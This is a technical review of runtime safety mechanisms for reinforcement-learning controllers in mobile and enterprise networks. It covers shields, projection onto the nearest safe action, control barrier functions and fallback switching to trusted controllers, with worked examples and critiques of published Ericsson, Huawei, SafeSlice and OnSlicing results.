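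Heck and colleagues therefore designed shields that keep the total risk within a limit but give the agent less freedom. One version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it permits actions it blocked to be taken in future if the total risk would stay within the limit. They tested it on a power-management task with a limit of 1%, using an agent that had a 47.9% chance of failure without a shield. A shield that limited how far each action's risk could exceed the lowest available risk let every action through, so the chance of failure did not change. The new shield reduced it to about 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's actions. A shield that permitted no avoidable risk allowed 77%, so the new shield gave the agent little extra freedom at this strict limit. With a limit of 20%, the new shield allowed 87%.

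In timing tests on four models, this version handled at least 700 decisions a second, or about 1.4 milliseconds each, which would fit within the fastest O-RAN control loops. But the largest model had only 87,000 states, and all the tests used small grids, simulated drones or power management.

### Ericsson's shield for antenna tilt

In *Safe RAN control*, Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021) at Ericsson applied shielding to a simulated radio network. Their shield checks the network's KPIs against an explicit rule, whereas another Ericsson design compares the agent with trusted baselines. They note that earlier work on shielding assumed a ready-made model, which is hard to obtain for a radio network, so they learned one from data.

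An agent first trains in a simulator, and the software records the state, action, reward and next state at every step. A full state contains the cell's tilt and 15 to 45 other values. Dividing just 15 values into ten ranges each would give 10¹⁵ states, so the software keeps only the values that appear in the operator's rule. A rule about coverage and signal quality, with ten ranges for each, needs only 100 states. The software then uses the records to build a model of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Nikou and colleagues left for future work the question of how much accuracy this simplification loses.

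The software translates the opposite of the rule into an automaton and combines it with the learned model. It then searches the combined graph for unsafe traces, which are sequences of states that break the rule. The search can be depth-first, following one path as far as possible before trying another. The shield blocks any action that has at least a 10% probability of leading to an unsafe trace. In the earlier tilt example, it would block only tilting down.

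The search may also find no safe trace. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (2021), a shorter paper on the same system, tells the operator to modify or relax the rule then. Nikou and colleagues did this by trial and error, although Ericsson describes the procedure as "purely automated". An operator who keeps loosening a rule until the software accepts it may end up with a rule that no longer protects the service.

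The demonstration covered 21 cells and 2,000 users. An engineer could select a cell, choose a rule from a list, switch the shield on or off, and see which actions it allowed and blocked. Under a rule about interference, coverage and quality, the share of safe states rose from 76% without the shield to 81.6% with it, and the total reward rose by 68.5%. Nikou and colleagues suggest that the reward rose because the shield kept coverage and quality in a good range. Under a second rule, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639 with the shield.

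These results show an improvement, but nearly a fifth of the states were still unsafe under the first rule. The researchers note that a threshold below 10% would make the shield stricter. The data for the model also came from simulation, so the experiment did not test how well the shield works when its model differs from a real network. The gain in reward is hard to interpret because the reported totals are positive, but the paper's reward formula, the same as in the tilt example at the start, can never give a value above zero.

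The first rule also shows how a formula can differ from its intended meaning. Nikou and colleagues explain it as a requirement that interference, coverage and quality never become bad together, but the formula requires all three to be good at every step. The shield enforces the formula, so it treats a drop in quality alone as a violation, even though the explanation allows it.

The second rule requires high coverage and high quality eventually. A month of poor coverage does not break it, because coverage could still improve later. According to the 2025 review, a shield can keep an agent out of states from which it can no longer reach a goal, but this does not guarantee that the agent will reach it. An operator who wants a deadline has to write one into the rule, for example by requiring coverage to recover within ten steps.

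### Wrong models and large models

Every guarantee so far holds only for the model. The queue model assumes that 30 blocks always stop the queue from growing, so if the slice later needs 40, the queue can reach level 3 even if the agent takes only allowed actions.

A further weakness of Alshiekh and colleagues' method is that the shield allows every action once the network behaves in a way the model rules out. Their calculation requires the shield to work only where the model is correct, so it counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent. An operator would need a separate alarm to detect such behaviour and bring in another controller.

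A more detailed model usually has more states, and each additional cell multiplies the number. Suppose a cell has 16 possible tilt angles and three KPIs, each divided into five ranges. That gives 16 × 5³, or 2,000 states. Two cells together have 4 million, and three have 8 billion. According to the 2025 review, the best current methods can handle billions of states, so three cells may be near the limit, and Ericsson's simulation had 21.

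Ericsson's system avoids this growth by controlling each cell independently. However, a model of one cell may miss a coverage hole that can form between two cells when both antennas tilt down, even if either change alone would have been harmless.

Jansen and colleagues reduced the size of the problem in other ways for a shield they tested on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. They left out the dots, which do not affect safety, and this cut the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They also looked only ten steps ahead and calculated the danger from each ghost separately. The largest shield still took about six hours to compute on one processor core. With one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with a shield and 4% without. With four ghosts on a larger board, the shielded agent won none, because the ghosts could surround the player in ways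 that a ten-step shield did not prevent. Neighbouring cells in a network could cause a similar problem, since their effects also combine.

Newer tools make shields easier to build and use. Pranger and Könighofer's library, TempestPy, computes the risk of every action from a model and a safety rule, and connects the shield to standard reinforcement learning software. The user has to write the model, except for a set of grid worlds where the software generates it. The researchers tested the library on these grid worlds. The user must also supply a function that matches each observation to a state in the model. If that function classed a congested cell as quiet, the shield would look up the wrong actions. TempestPy has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

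*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool for systems that combine continuous quantities with discrete events. The tool can rewrite a large shield as a smaller decision tree that makes exactly the same decisions. This saves memory when the shield is in use, but someone still has to supply the model.

### Learning the model while the agent runs

Ericsson's shield could not protect the agent that collected the data for the shield's model. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a live network it would expose users to the exploration that the shield is meant to prevent.

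Collecting enough data can also take a long time. To distinguish an action that causes a coverage hole 1% of the time from one that does so 4% of the time, an operator has to estimate each rate to within 1.5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a general but cautious statistical bound, requires about 8,200 observations of each action for 95% confidence. At one decision every 15 minutes, that is about 85 days for a single action in a single state.

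Brorholt and colleagues try to shorten the unprotected period by learning the model, the shield and the agent's policy together. Their method requires the user to know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. It estimates each probability as a range that narrows as data accumulates. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

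They tested the method on five small simulated tasks, none of them a communication network. In most of the tasks, the cautious shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities. In a task where the agent had to collect rewards near a gravity well without crashing, an agent trained without a shield learned a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of runs, compared with about 4% for an agent trained with the learned shield. But the agent with the learned shield had an average reward of 8.3, compared with 19.9 for an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

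This method protects the agent only partly at first. For the first 1,000 training runs, the cautious shield had no data, so almost every action looked unsafe and it mostly fell back on the actions with the lowest estimated risk. The agent also ignored the shield in 5% of its decisions and picked an action at random. Brorholt and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because an agent can't learn which unfamiliar actions are safe if the shield blocks them all. In two of the five tasks, agents that explored only the actions the shield allowed missed better routes.

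*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a strict safety guarantee, including during training, but only if the safety-related behaviour of the system is known beforehand. An operator who lacks a model of this behaviour for a live network could start with a simple one that overstates the risks and relax it as measurements come in. The agent would perform worse at first, but users would not be exposed to dangerous actions just so that the shield could learn to block them.

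## Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one

A shield computed from a model needs a list of the network's states, which soon becomes too long, whereas projection needs only a prediction of whether the proposed action will break a limit in the next step. If the gate predicts a violation, it replaces the action with the closest one that stays within every limit. This works best when an action is a set of numbers, such as blocks or traffic shares, because distance between actions is then easy to define.

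### The arithmetic of projection

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wrote the task as an optimisation problem that the gate solves at every step:

$$\min_{a'} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a'-a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(s,a') \le C_i \;\; \text{for every } i$$

Here a is the proposed action, a′ is the executed action, s is the state, each c is a predicted cost such as a slice's latency, and C is the limit on that cost. The squared distance is the sum of the squared changes to the numbers that make up the action.

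In the running example, the agent proposes (20, 70, 10), the urgent slice needs 30 blocks, and the base station has 100. Clipping each number to its physical range of 0 to 100 would leave this unsafe action unchanged. The urgent slice needs 10 more blocks, which must come from the other two. Taking x blocks from broadband and 10 − x from the sensors gives a squared distance of 100 + x² + (10 − x)², which is smallest when x is 5. The gate therefore executes (30, 65, 5), which leaves the sensor slice with half the blocks it needs. Adding the sensor slice's minimum of 10 as a second limit changes the answer to (30, 60, 10) and raises the squared distance from 150 to 200.

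Projection therefore protects only services with an explicit limit. The result also depends on how the gate measures distance. If it sums absolute rather than squared changes, every way of taking 10 blocks from the other two slices has a distance of 20, so (30, 65, 5) and (30, 60, 10) are equally close.

The calculation is very quick if the predicted cost is linear in the action. Dalal and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate, for each state, how strongly each number in the action affects the cost. Calling this list of sensitivities g, and assuming that at most one limit forces a change, the solution is:

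$$a' = a - \left[\frac{c(s,a) - C}{g^{\top} g}\right]^{+} g$$

The plus sign turns negative values into zero, so a safe action passes unchanged. Suppose the urgent slice gets 20 blocks and the model predicts a latency of 8 milliseconds, above the limit of 6 milliseconds. If each extra block lowers the latency by 0.2 milliseconds, then g is (−0.2, 0, 0), the fraction is 2 / 0.04 = 50, and the correction adds 50 × 0.2 = 10 blocks.

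The result is (30, 70, 10), which adds up to 110 blocks in a cell that has 100. The formula assumes that only one limit requires a change to the action, but when slices share a fixed total, both the total and the latency limit usually require one. For such cases, Dalal and colleagues mention using a general solver or searching through the possible combinations of binding limits.

They tested the formula on simulated physics tasks in which an agent had to move an object without touching any boundary. They first trained the cost model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and the agent then broke no limits during its own training. They set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries because a moving object cannot stop instantly. They restricted the method to systems in which one or a few corrected actions can restore safety. A queue may not be such a system, since a one-step check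 was not enough in the queue model used earlier to explain shields.

### SafeSlice's search over allocations

SafeSlice, a slicing system by Nagib and colleagues, applies projection to a simulated base station that serves voice, video and virtual reality (VR) gaming. Every 100 milliseconds, the agent observes each slice's share of the recent traffic and proposes a share of the bandwidth for each. A separate model then predicts the average latency each slice's users would experience over the next 100 milliseconds. The latency limits are 20 milliseconds for voice, 12 for video, and 10 or 5 for gaming.

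The latency model is a set of 100 decision trees built with XGBoost. Its inputs are the traffic shares, the proposed allocation and the latency that followed the previous action. Decision trees don't provide the sensitivities that the formula above needs, so SafeSlice searches a fixed list of allocations instead. It predicts the latency of each, discards those that would break a limit, and executes the remaining one nearest the proposal. Nagib and colleagues chose the nearest so that the replacement would use about as few resources as the proposal.

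A search like this is practical only when there are few possible allocations. There are 5,151 ways to divide 100 blocks among three slices, but more than four trillion to divide them among ten. The published algorithm also has no rule for states in which every allocation fails, which can happen when a cell is overloaded.

The reward gives equal weight to saving resources and keeping latency low:

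$$R = 0.5\left(1-\frac{\text{bandwidth used}}{\text{total bandwidth}}\right) + 0.5\sum_s W_s\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_{1,s}(l_s-c_{2,s})}}$$

For slice s, W is its priority, l is its average latency, c₂ is the highest acceptable latency and c₁ is the steepness of the penalty. With c₂ at 10 milliseconds and c₁ at 1, the fraction is 0.88 at 8 milliseconds, 0.5 at 10 and 0.12 at 12, so the agent loses reward even before latency reaches the limit. This part of the design addresses average latency over a long period, while the projection covers each 100-millisecond window.

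The gaming traffic came from recordings of two real VR games played under different data-rate limits, and mathematical models generated the voice and video traffic. Nagib and colleagues trained the agents and then tested them for 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes of network time. They tested the agents on familiar and unfamiliar traffic, each with the original gaming limit of 10 milliseconds and with a stricter limit of 5 milliseconds.

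The experiments compared SafeSlice with an agent that had the same reward but no gate, and with a Lagrangian agent, which adjusts its penalty for high latency automatically. SafeSlice reduced long-run average latency by up to 83.23%, violations in individual windows by up to 93.24%, and resource use by up to 22.13%. These are the best results from several comparisons, and they do not all come from the same competitor. The agent without a gate used the fewest resources, but it broke the long-run latency limit in all four tests. The resource saving is relative to the Lagrangian agent, which kept violations low only under conditions like those of its training.

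SafeSlice still had some violations, and had more when the gaming limit changed. Nagib and colleagues suggest that errors in the latency model matter more under a stricter limit. They also say that SafeSlice performed almost as well as a version with a perfect latency model, but they give no figures. If that holds for violations too, many of the remaining violations must have another cause, such as windows in which no allocation could have met the limit.

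SafeSlice did less well in a later comparison, *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN* (Hussain, Gurer and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt it for a simulated cell with six users with urgent traffic and eight broadband users. SafeSlice missed 4.22% of packet deadlines, compared with 3.73% for two simple schedulers that always reserved half the blocks for urgent traffic. It also left 37% of the blocks unused, because its reward favours saving them, and the worst-served broadband user received only 0.48 megabits per second.

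The rebuilt version differed from the original in several ways, and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that its latency model did not meet all the original criteria. The measure also differed, because SafeSlice limits the average latency in a window. An average of 9 milliseconds can include many packets that take 14, so an operator whose contract limits the latency of individual packets would need a model that predicts late packets.

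### Prediction errors and safety margins

A learned cost model reduces violations because it flags most of the clearly bad actions. It cannot guarantee zero violations, because projection tends to select actions right at the limit, where even a small prediction error matters. In the running example, the predicted latency for (30, 60, 10) is exactly at the 6-millisecond limit. If the true latency is 0.5 milliseconds higher than predicted, the gate has replaced one unsafe action with another. With the same error, it would also approve a proposal with 32 blocks for the urgent slice, which has a predicted latency of 5.6 milliseconds but a true latency of 6.1.

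A margin of 0.5 milliseconds would prevent both mistakes. The gate would then accept only predictions of 5.5 milliseconds or less, which requires 33 blocks, so it would execute (33, 57, 10). Broadband would lose 3 of its 60 blocks, or 5%, even when the prediction is accurate and the margin unnecessary.

SafeSlice's latency model had a root-mean-square error of 4.42 milliseconds on latencies between 0 and 50 milliseconds. If its errors were normally distributed with that spread at every latency, an allocation with a predicted latency of exactly 10 milliseconds would exceed 10 half the time. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a margin of about 7.3 milliseconds, so the gate could accept only predictions below 2.7 milliseconds. With the stricter limit of 5 milliseconds, no prediction could pass. The model's errors are probably smaller at low latencies, so this calculation probably overstates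 the margin needed, and one overall error figure is not enough to set it.

Searching many allocations adds to the risk. If several allocations would exceed the limit, the only ones that pass the check are those whose latency the model underestimates. The model's errors on executed actions can therefore be worse than on a random test set.

Hussain and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of adding a margin in their system. Learned policies assign blocks to users every 10 milliseconds, and a gate then checks whether each urgent user will get enough capacity. If not, it takes only as many blocks as needed from broadband, up to two of the cell's 24. The check adds a margin for unexpected traffic. After each interval, the software records the largest amount by which it underestimated any urgent user's traffic, and it sets the margin at about the 90th percentile of recent errors, a technique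 called conformal prediction. A second margin covers errors in predicting the radio channel.

| Version of the gate | Missed deadlines | Broadband throughput |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 7.06% | 28.99 Mbps |
| Gate without the traffic margin | 3.31% | 28.47 Mbps |
| Gate with both margins | 2.64% | 26.70 Mbps |

Without the traffic margin, the gate more than halved missed deadlines and reduced broadband throughput by less than 2%. Adding the margin prevented relatively few further misses and reduced throughput by another 6%. The further drop in misses was also smaller than the variation among the ten trained models in the test. The channel margin did not affect missed deadlines, because a wrong channel estimate caused no packet loss in the simulation. The figure without a gate comes from policies that were trained with the gate and had it switched off afterward.

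The traffic margin was also less reliable at the start of a burst, when it was most needed. It covered every urgent user's traffic in 90.6% of all intervals, but in only 72.3% of those in which a burst began, because a margin based on recent errors is too small when traffic changes suddenly. When moving two blocks is not enough, the gate moves the blocks that help most and executes the allocation anyway.

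### Limiting how fast the network approaches a boundary

A margin sets a fixed distance from the limit. A control barrier function instead restricts how fast the system may move towards the limit, with a stricter restriction the closer it gets. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), a paper on controller design, gives the standard condition, which in its simplest form is:

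$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h$$

The constant α sets how quickly h, the remaining safety margin, may shrink. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall any further. The gate executes whichever action meets this condition and is closest to the proposal. This is still a projection, but it also limits how fast h can fall. If the system starts in a safe state and some available action always meets the condition, the system stays safe.

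Suppose the urgent slice's queue must not exceed 100 packets, so h is 100 minus the queue length. Let α be 0.5 per second, and suppose 200 packets arrive each second and each block serves 5 packets a second. With 60 packets in the queue, h is 40 and the queue may grow by 20 packets a second, so the slice needs at least 36 blocks. At 90 packets, the queue may grow by only 5 packets a second, so the slice needs at least 39 blocks. At 100 packets, the queue may not grow at all, so the slice needs at least 40. A gate that acted only once the queue reached its limit would have to make the whole correction at once.

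If the slice can have at most 38 blocks, no allocation meets the condition once the queue passes 80 packets. For systems with linear equations, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where a safe action exists within the equipment's limits. Gates of this kind can also affect the system's long-run behaviour, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases in which the controlled system settles in an unwanted state or cycles endlessly.

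The guarantee depends on correct equations. If 220 packets arrive each second instead of 200, the queue keeps growing at the boundary even with 40 blocks. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) learned unknown equations during operation with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. They could then guarantee safety only "with high probability". They tested the method in simulations of a pendulum and of cars following one another, whose dynamics are smoother than those of bursty network traffic.

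### Huawei's load balancer

*Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions* (Dinh, Pham and Leguay, 2024), by researchers at Huawei, builds on that work with a gate for company networks. The simulated network connects a headquarters and three branches through private lines of 6 megabits per second and internet links of 15 megabits per second. For each pair of sites and each direction, the agent chooses what share of the traffic takes each route. Its reward favors low average delay and low load on the busiest link, and the gate must keep every link at or below 100% of its capacity.

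The gate uses random search to project unsafe proposals onto safe ones. When a proposal would overload a link, the software generates 20,000 variations that shift traffic from busy routes to quieter ones, then executes the one closest to the proposal that overloads no link. It predicts load by multiplying the measured traffic by the proposed share, so the gate needs no learned cost model. Despite the paper's title, the gate does not limit how fast a link may approach its capacity.

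The search covers only shifts of up to 0.3 in the traffic shares, so it can miss a safe split. Suppose a branch has 12 megabits per second to send and its private line can carry 6. If the agent puts 70% of the traffic on that line, the search can reduce the share to 50%, the nearest safe value. If the agent proposes 90%, the search can go no lower than 60%, or 7.2 megabits per second. The gate then applies the variation with the lowest peak load, which overloads the line by 20%. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe the result as "quasi-guaranteed to be safe".

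In the simulations, agents without the gate overloaded links early in training, and the network had to reject traffic. Of the three ways tried for choosing which traffic to shift, only the one that targeted overloaded routes led to no rejected traffic during training. With this gate, an agent that learned only from its current behaviour (the PPO algorithm) came close to the lowest possible delay. An agent that also reused old data (the DDPG algorithm) kept the links within capacity but had many spikes in delay. The capacity limit allows such spikes because, in the simulator's delay formula, a link at 99% of capacity has 50 times the queueing delay of the same link at 50%.

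In *Safe Load Balancing in Software-Defined-Networking* (2024), Dinh and colleagues moved to a simulator that models individual packets and real protocols, using the layout of Abilene, an 11-node research network. With the gate, the average delay after training was 6.73 milliseconds for the PPO agent and 6.97 for the DDPG agent. Both delays were slightly lower than without the gate, and lower than with a conventional method that splits traffic in proportion to capacity. The safety result was weaker than in the simple simulator. The researchers report that the gate lowered link loads during training, but that congestion still occurred on rare occasions.

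Search takes computing time. On a graphics processor, a trained agent took about 0.07 to 0.08 seconds per decision with the gate and roughly 0.004 without it. Training took about 13 hours with the gate and less than one without it. That decision time is short enough for Huawei's controller, which collects statistics every five minutes, but too long for the fastest xApps. With such a long interval between measurements, traffic can rise after one and overload a link that the gate left at exactly 100%.

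Dinh and colleagues also point out that a limit on link load is easy to check because a formula exists for the load. For limits such as a maximum packet error rate, they suggest estimating the safe region with Gaussian processes, which would bring back the prediction errors that their current gate avoids.

### Verifying radio transmissions before they happen

When an action consists of choices from a list, the nearest safe action is the one that changes the fewest choices. Ibrahim and Nordin (2026), in *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy*, propose such a gate for an agent that decides which devices may transmit at the same time. A table called a conflict graph lists the pairs of devices that would interfere with each other. If the agent proposes a set that contains such a pair, the gate removes devices until no conflicts remain. The paper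 calls the result a mathematical certificate of safety.

The certificate is limited because the gate ensures only that no listed pair of devices transmits together. The paper does not prove that this keeps interference within limits. It defines a device's signal quality as its received power divided by the combined power of all other transmitting devices plus noise. Suppose three devices each have a received power of 1, with noise of 0.1 and a required quality of 0.6. Any two can transmit together, because each has a quality of 1 / 1.1, or 0.91, so the graph shows no conflict among the three. But if all three transmit, each device's quality falls to 1 / 2.1, or 0.48, which is below the requirement.

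The correction is also not always the nearest one, because the gate builds the safe set by adding devices one at a time. If one device conflicts with three others that are compatible with each other, and the gate adds that device before the others, it drops all three, even though dropping only the one would have been enough.

The evidence for the rest of the proposal comes from simulations with 30 devices, four channels and 1,000 time slots per run. An agent without a gate served about 4,000 packets per run, one with only the conflict check served 2,300 to 2,700, and the full design served about 1,000. The full design adds a budget that starts at 8 and falls by 4 each time the gate corrects the agent. When the budget is below 6, only one device may transmit, so a single correction is enough to trigger the restriction. The restriction applied to all but about one in a thousand decisions.

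Both gated versions executed only schedules that had passed the conflict check, so by that standard the budget cut throughput by more than half without adding safety. A scheduler with no learning could also send one packet per slot. The figure of 4,000 packets is also doubtful because it equals the maximum of four packets in every slot, even though the gated agents' proposals contained conflicts in nearly every slot. This suggests that the simulation counted packets as delivered even when devices interfered. Ibrahim and Nordin expect a larger budget to restore throughput, but they report results only for the strict setting.

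## Handing control to a trusted controller

Projection changes an unsafe proposal as little as possible. A fallback switch instead discards the proposal and lets a second controller, which the operator already trusts, choose the action, often for many steps in a row. In the running example, the gate would drop (20, 70, 10) and execute the trusted controller's action, say (35, 55, 10). Broadband then gets 5 fewer blocks than it would under projection, because the trusted controller follows its own cautious rules. However, the gate does not have to search for the nearest safe action, and it can handle problems that take many steps to clear, such as a long queue.

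Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The switching rule has no general form, so engineers have to design it for each system.

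### When to switch and when to switch back

The simplest trigger is a measurement passing a threshold, such as a queue exceeding a set length. It needs no model, but it reacts only after the agent has done some damage. A trigger can also test the proposed action before it takes effect. In *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn on real hardware, a trained model estimates how risky each proposed action is and how uncertain that estimate is. A recovery controller takes over if either number is too high, so an unfamiliar action can fail the test even when its predicted risk is low.

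How early the gate must switch depends on what the trusted controller can still correct. Suppose again that the urgent slice's queue must not exceed 100 packets, that 200 packets arrive each second, and that each block serves 5 packets a second. An agent that gives the slice 20 blocks lets the queue grow by 100 packets a second. The trusted controller would give it 50 blocks, which shortens the queue by 50 packets a second. If measurements reach the gate half a second late, the queue grows by another 50 packets before the gate can respond, so the gate has to switch when the reading reaches 50. If the cell can spare only 38 blocks for the slice, the queue grows under either controller and will eventually exceed 100 packets whatever threshold the gate uses.

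*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit for mobile robots. The learned controller may act only in states from which the trusted controller is certain to bring the robot back. If engineers can certify only a small set of such states, the monitor switches more often than necessary. Jäger and colleagues therefore work out the set for the robot's current situation during operation, and keep several trusted controllers to choose from. Their robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

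Control must also return to the agent eventually, or the operator gains little from having one. If it returns as soon as the queue drops below the switching threshold, an agent whose policy has not changed will push the queue up again, and the two controllers will keep alternating. A designer can prevent this by setting a stricter condition for the return than for the switch, such as an empty queue. SEVI returns control once the agent's proposals pass both tests. This rule keeps the agent in charge for longer but does not by itself stop the controllers from alternating.

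### Switching when conditions are unfamiliar

A learned controller often fails when the network differs from the one it trained on, so signs of unfamiliar conditions can trigger the switch to a trusted controller. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar tested this idea on video streaming in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The learned controller, Pensieve, picks the quality of each four-second piece of video. The fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored.

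The experiments used six sets of network conditions: two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four synthetic. When the training and test conditions came from the same set, Pensieve always beat the simple rule. In the 30 combinations where they came from different sets, the rule usually won, and Pensieve sometimes did worse than choosing the quality at random.

The researchers compared three warning signals. One measures whether recent throughput resembles the training data. The other two measure how much the outputs of five copies differ, with each copy trained from a different random starting point. One of these uses copies of the agent, and the other uses copies of its estimate of future reward. The researchers set the thresholds so that all three versions did equally well in familiar conditions, scoring between Pensieve and the simple rule.

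In unfamiliar conditions, all three versions had a better worst case, mean and median than Pensieve alone. The check on throughput had the best worst case and mean. Disagreement among agents was the least reliable signal, with a mean score below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the copies had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions, and the threshold for disagreement had to be set high.

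A threshold that is too sensitive hands control to the fallback when the agent would have done better, and one that is too tolerant leaves the agent in charge when it is failing. To avoid reacting to noise, the throughput check required three warnings in a row, or about 12 seconds of video. The checks took 0.5 to 4 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for an xApp.

However, an agent can also propose unsafe actions in familiar conditions, which none of these signals is designed to detect. The agent in the running example would propose (20, 70, 10) even in traffic it has seen thousands of times.

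### Ericsson's antenna tilt architecture

Aumayr and colleagues designed their tilt system for several learning agents and several trusted baselines. At each step, a shield collects a proposed tilt change from every agent and baseline, chooses one to execute, and reports the executed change to all of them. A baseline may be reliable in only part of the network, so an operator can combine baselines that cover different areas.

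The researchers tested two learning algorithms and two baselines on their simulated network of 21 cells and 2,000 users. The baselines were the operator's existing rules and a neural network trained on records of past tilt changes. They ran every experiment with six random seeds.

They also tested two ways of choosing among the proposals. One uses a state predictor, a neural network that predicts a cell's three KPIs after a given tilt change. The shield runs every proposal through the predictor and executes the one with the best predicted result. Suppose the agent proposes tilting down, the baseline proposes no change, and the predictor shows that tilting down would raise the coverage risk from 0.2 to 0.3 with no other effect. The shield then leaves the tilt unchanged. It needs no separate condition for returning control to the agent, because it executes the agent's proposal whenever that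 proposal has the best predicted result.

The quality of this choice depends on how accurate the predictions are. Aumayr and colleagues trained the predictor on data from the same simulator they used for the experiments, which favours the predictor. They report that a predictor trained on records from a real network performed about as well, but warn that accuracy drops on unfamiliar data.

The other method, called the k-shield, executes a baseline's action with probability k and the agent's action otherwise. At first k is close to 1. In the main experiments, the software lowered k by 0.1 if the average reward over the last two episodes was no lower than over the previous two. The k-shield never checks the agent's proposed action, so a harmful tilt change is as likely to reach the network as a good one.

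A drop in k is also weak evidence that the agent has improved, because while k is near 1, most of the reward comes from the baseline's actions. If rewards only fluctuated at random, about half of the comparisons would lower k, and it would reach zero after roughly 20 comparisons, or 40 episodes, even if the agent had learned nothing. The formula cannot raise k again, so the agent would then act without any protection, which makes the k-shield closer to a schedule for introducing an agent than to a check on its actions.

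With both methods, the protected agents performed about as well as the baseline from the start and later beat it in most cases. The shield slightly delayed their convergence. When the researchers supplied both baselines, the state predictor could pick the better proposal at each step. The k-shield did best when they gave more weight to the operator's rules, which were the better baseline, so an operator who uses the k-shield has to know in advance which baseline to favour.

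The agents use a discount factor of zero, which suits a predictor that looks one step ahead. The experiments did not test for harm that builds up over several steps, and a proposal with the best KPIs at the next step could still cause harm later.

In a companion paper from the same company, *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020) train a new policy entirely from records of what a baseline did, rather than switching controllers during operation. They aim to improve on the baseline, not just match it. The method counts how often the records contain each action in similar states. The new policy must choose rare actions with the same probability as the baseline, but among common actions it can prefer the one with the highest estimated value. If the count below which an action is considered rare is set very high, the new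 policy copies the baseline, and if it is set to zero, the baseline has no influence.

On a simulated network of the same size, the operator's rules averaged a reward of −0.219 and the new policy −0.151. The best policy the researchers found averaged −0.141, so the new policy closed 87% of the gap. The average over the worst 5% of runs also improved, from −0.309 to −0.224. For the worst cell, the paper lists 0.295 for the new policy and −0.295 for the best one, but the first figure is probably missing a minus sign.

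Performance depended heavily on the threshold, especially in the worst cell. The published formula for the count is puzzling. It sums the distances from a state to the recorded states, so taken literally, it would give the least familiar states the highest counts.

Nothing checks the finished policy's individual actions, so an operator could combine the two Ericsson designs by training a policy this way and then using the state predictor to check its actions when it runs.

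### OnSlicing's prediction of what the baseline can still achieve

OnSlicing, by Liu and colleagues, switches based on a daily cost budget. After every decision, each slice reports a cost between 0 and 1 that measures how far its performance fell short of the SLA. A video slice that needs 30 frames per second and gets 20 has a cost of 0.33. The average cost over the day's 96 decisions is limited to 5%, so the daily budget is 4.8.

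After each decision, a neural network estimates the total cost the slice would have for the rest of the day if the baseline took over now. Its output is a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The baseline takes over when

$$\text{cost so far} + \mu + \eta\,\sigma \;\ge\; T\, C_{\max}$$

where T is the number of decisions in the day, C is the limit on the average cost, and η sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose a slice has a cost so far of 3.8, and the network predicts 0.6 for the rest of the day under the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If η is 1, the left side is 4.7 and the agent stays in control. If η is 2, it is 5.0 and the baseline takes over.

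The rule leaves the agent in control only while the baseline should still be able to finish the day within the budget. This resembles the winning region of a shield, except that the guarantee is statistical and covers the day's total, not each step. The rule also does not check the agent's next action. In the example with η at 1, if the slice failed completely at the next decision, the cost so far would rise by 1 to 4.8, which would use up the whole budget before the baseline had made any decisions.

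Once the baseline takes over, it stays in charge until the end of the day. In one case from Liu and colleagues, a sudden rise in cost in the video slice triggered the switch at the 12th decision, and resource use rose from about 20% to 35%. At one decision every 15 minutes, the agent would have had no control for the remaining 21 hours or so. Waiting until the next day stops the controllers from alternating, but gives the agent less experience to learn from. The researchers chose a learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, partly because an algorithm with less steady performance would trigger the baseline too often.

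The testbed ran open-source 4G and 5G software on ordinary computers with radio boards. Three smartphones sat in a metal cage that kept out interference. One slice served augmented reality, with a limit of 500 milliseconds on the average round trip. Another carried high-definition video. The third served remote control of devices, which required 99.999% reliability. The traffic followed records from base stations in the Italian province of Trento. Each 15-minute interval took 5 seconds on the testbed.

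Each slice had its own agent, which set the slice's radio capacity, network bandwidth, computing power and memory, among other things. The following results cover the whole online learning phase:

| Version of OnSlicing | Resources used | Average SLA violation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on predicted cost | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| Switches only once the budget is exceeded | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| Never switches | 29.64% | 2.94% |
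| Switches on predictions with large added errors | 52.91% | 1.03% |

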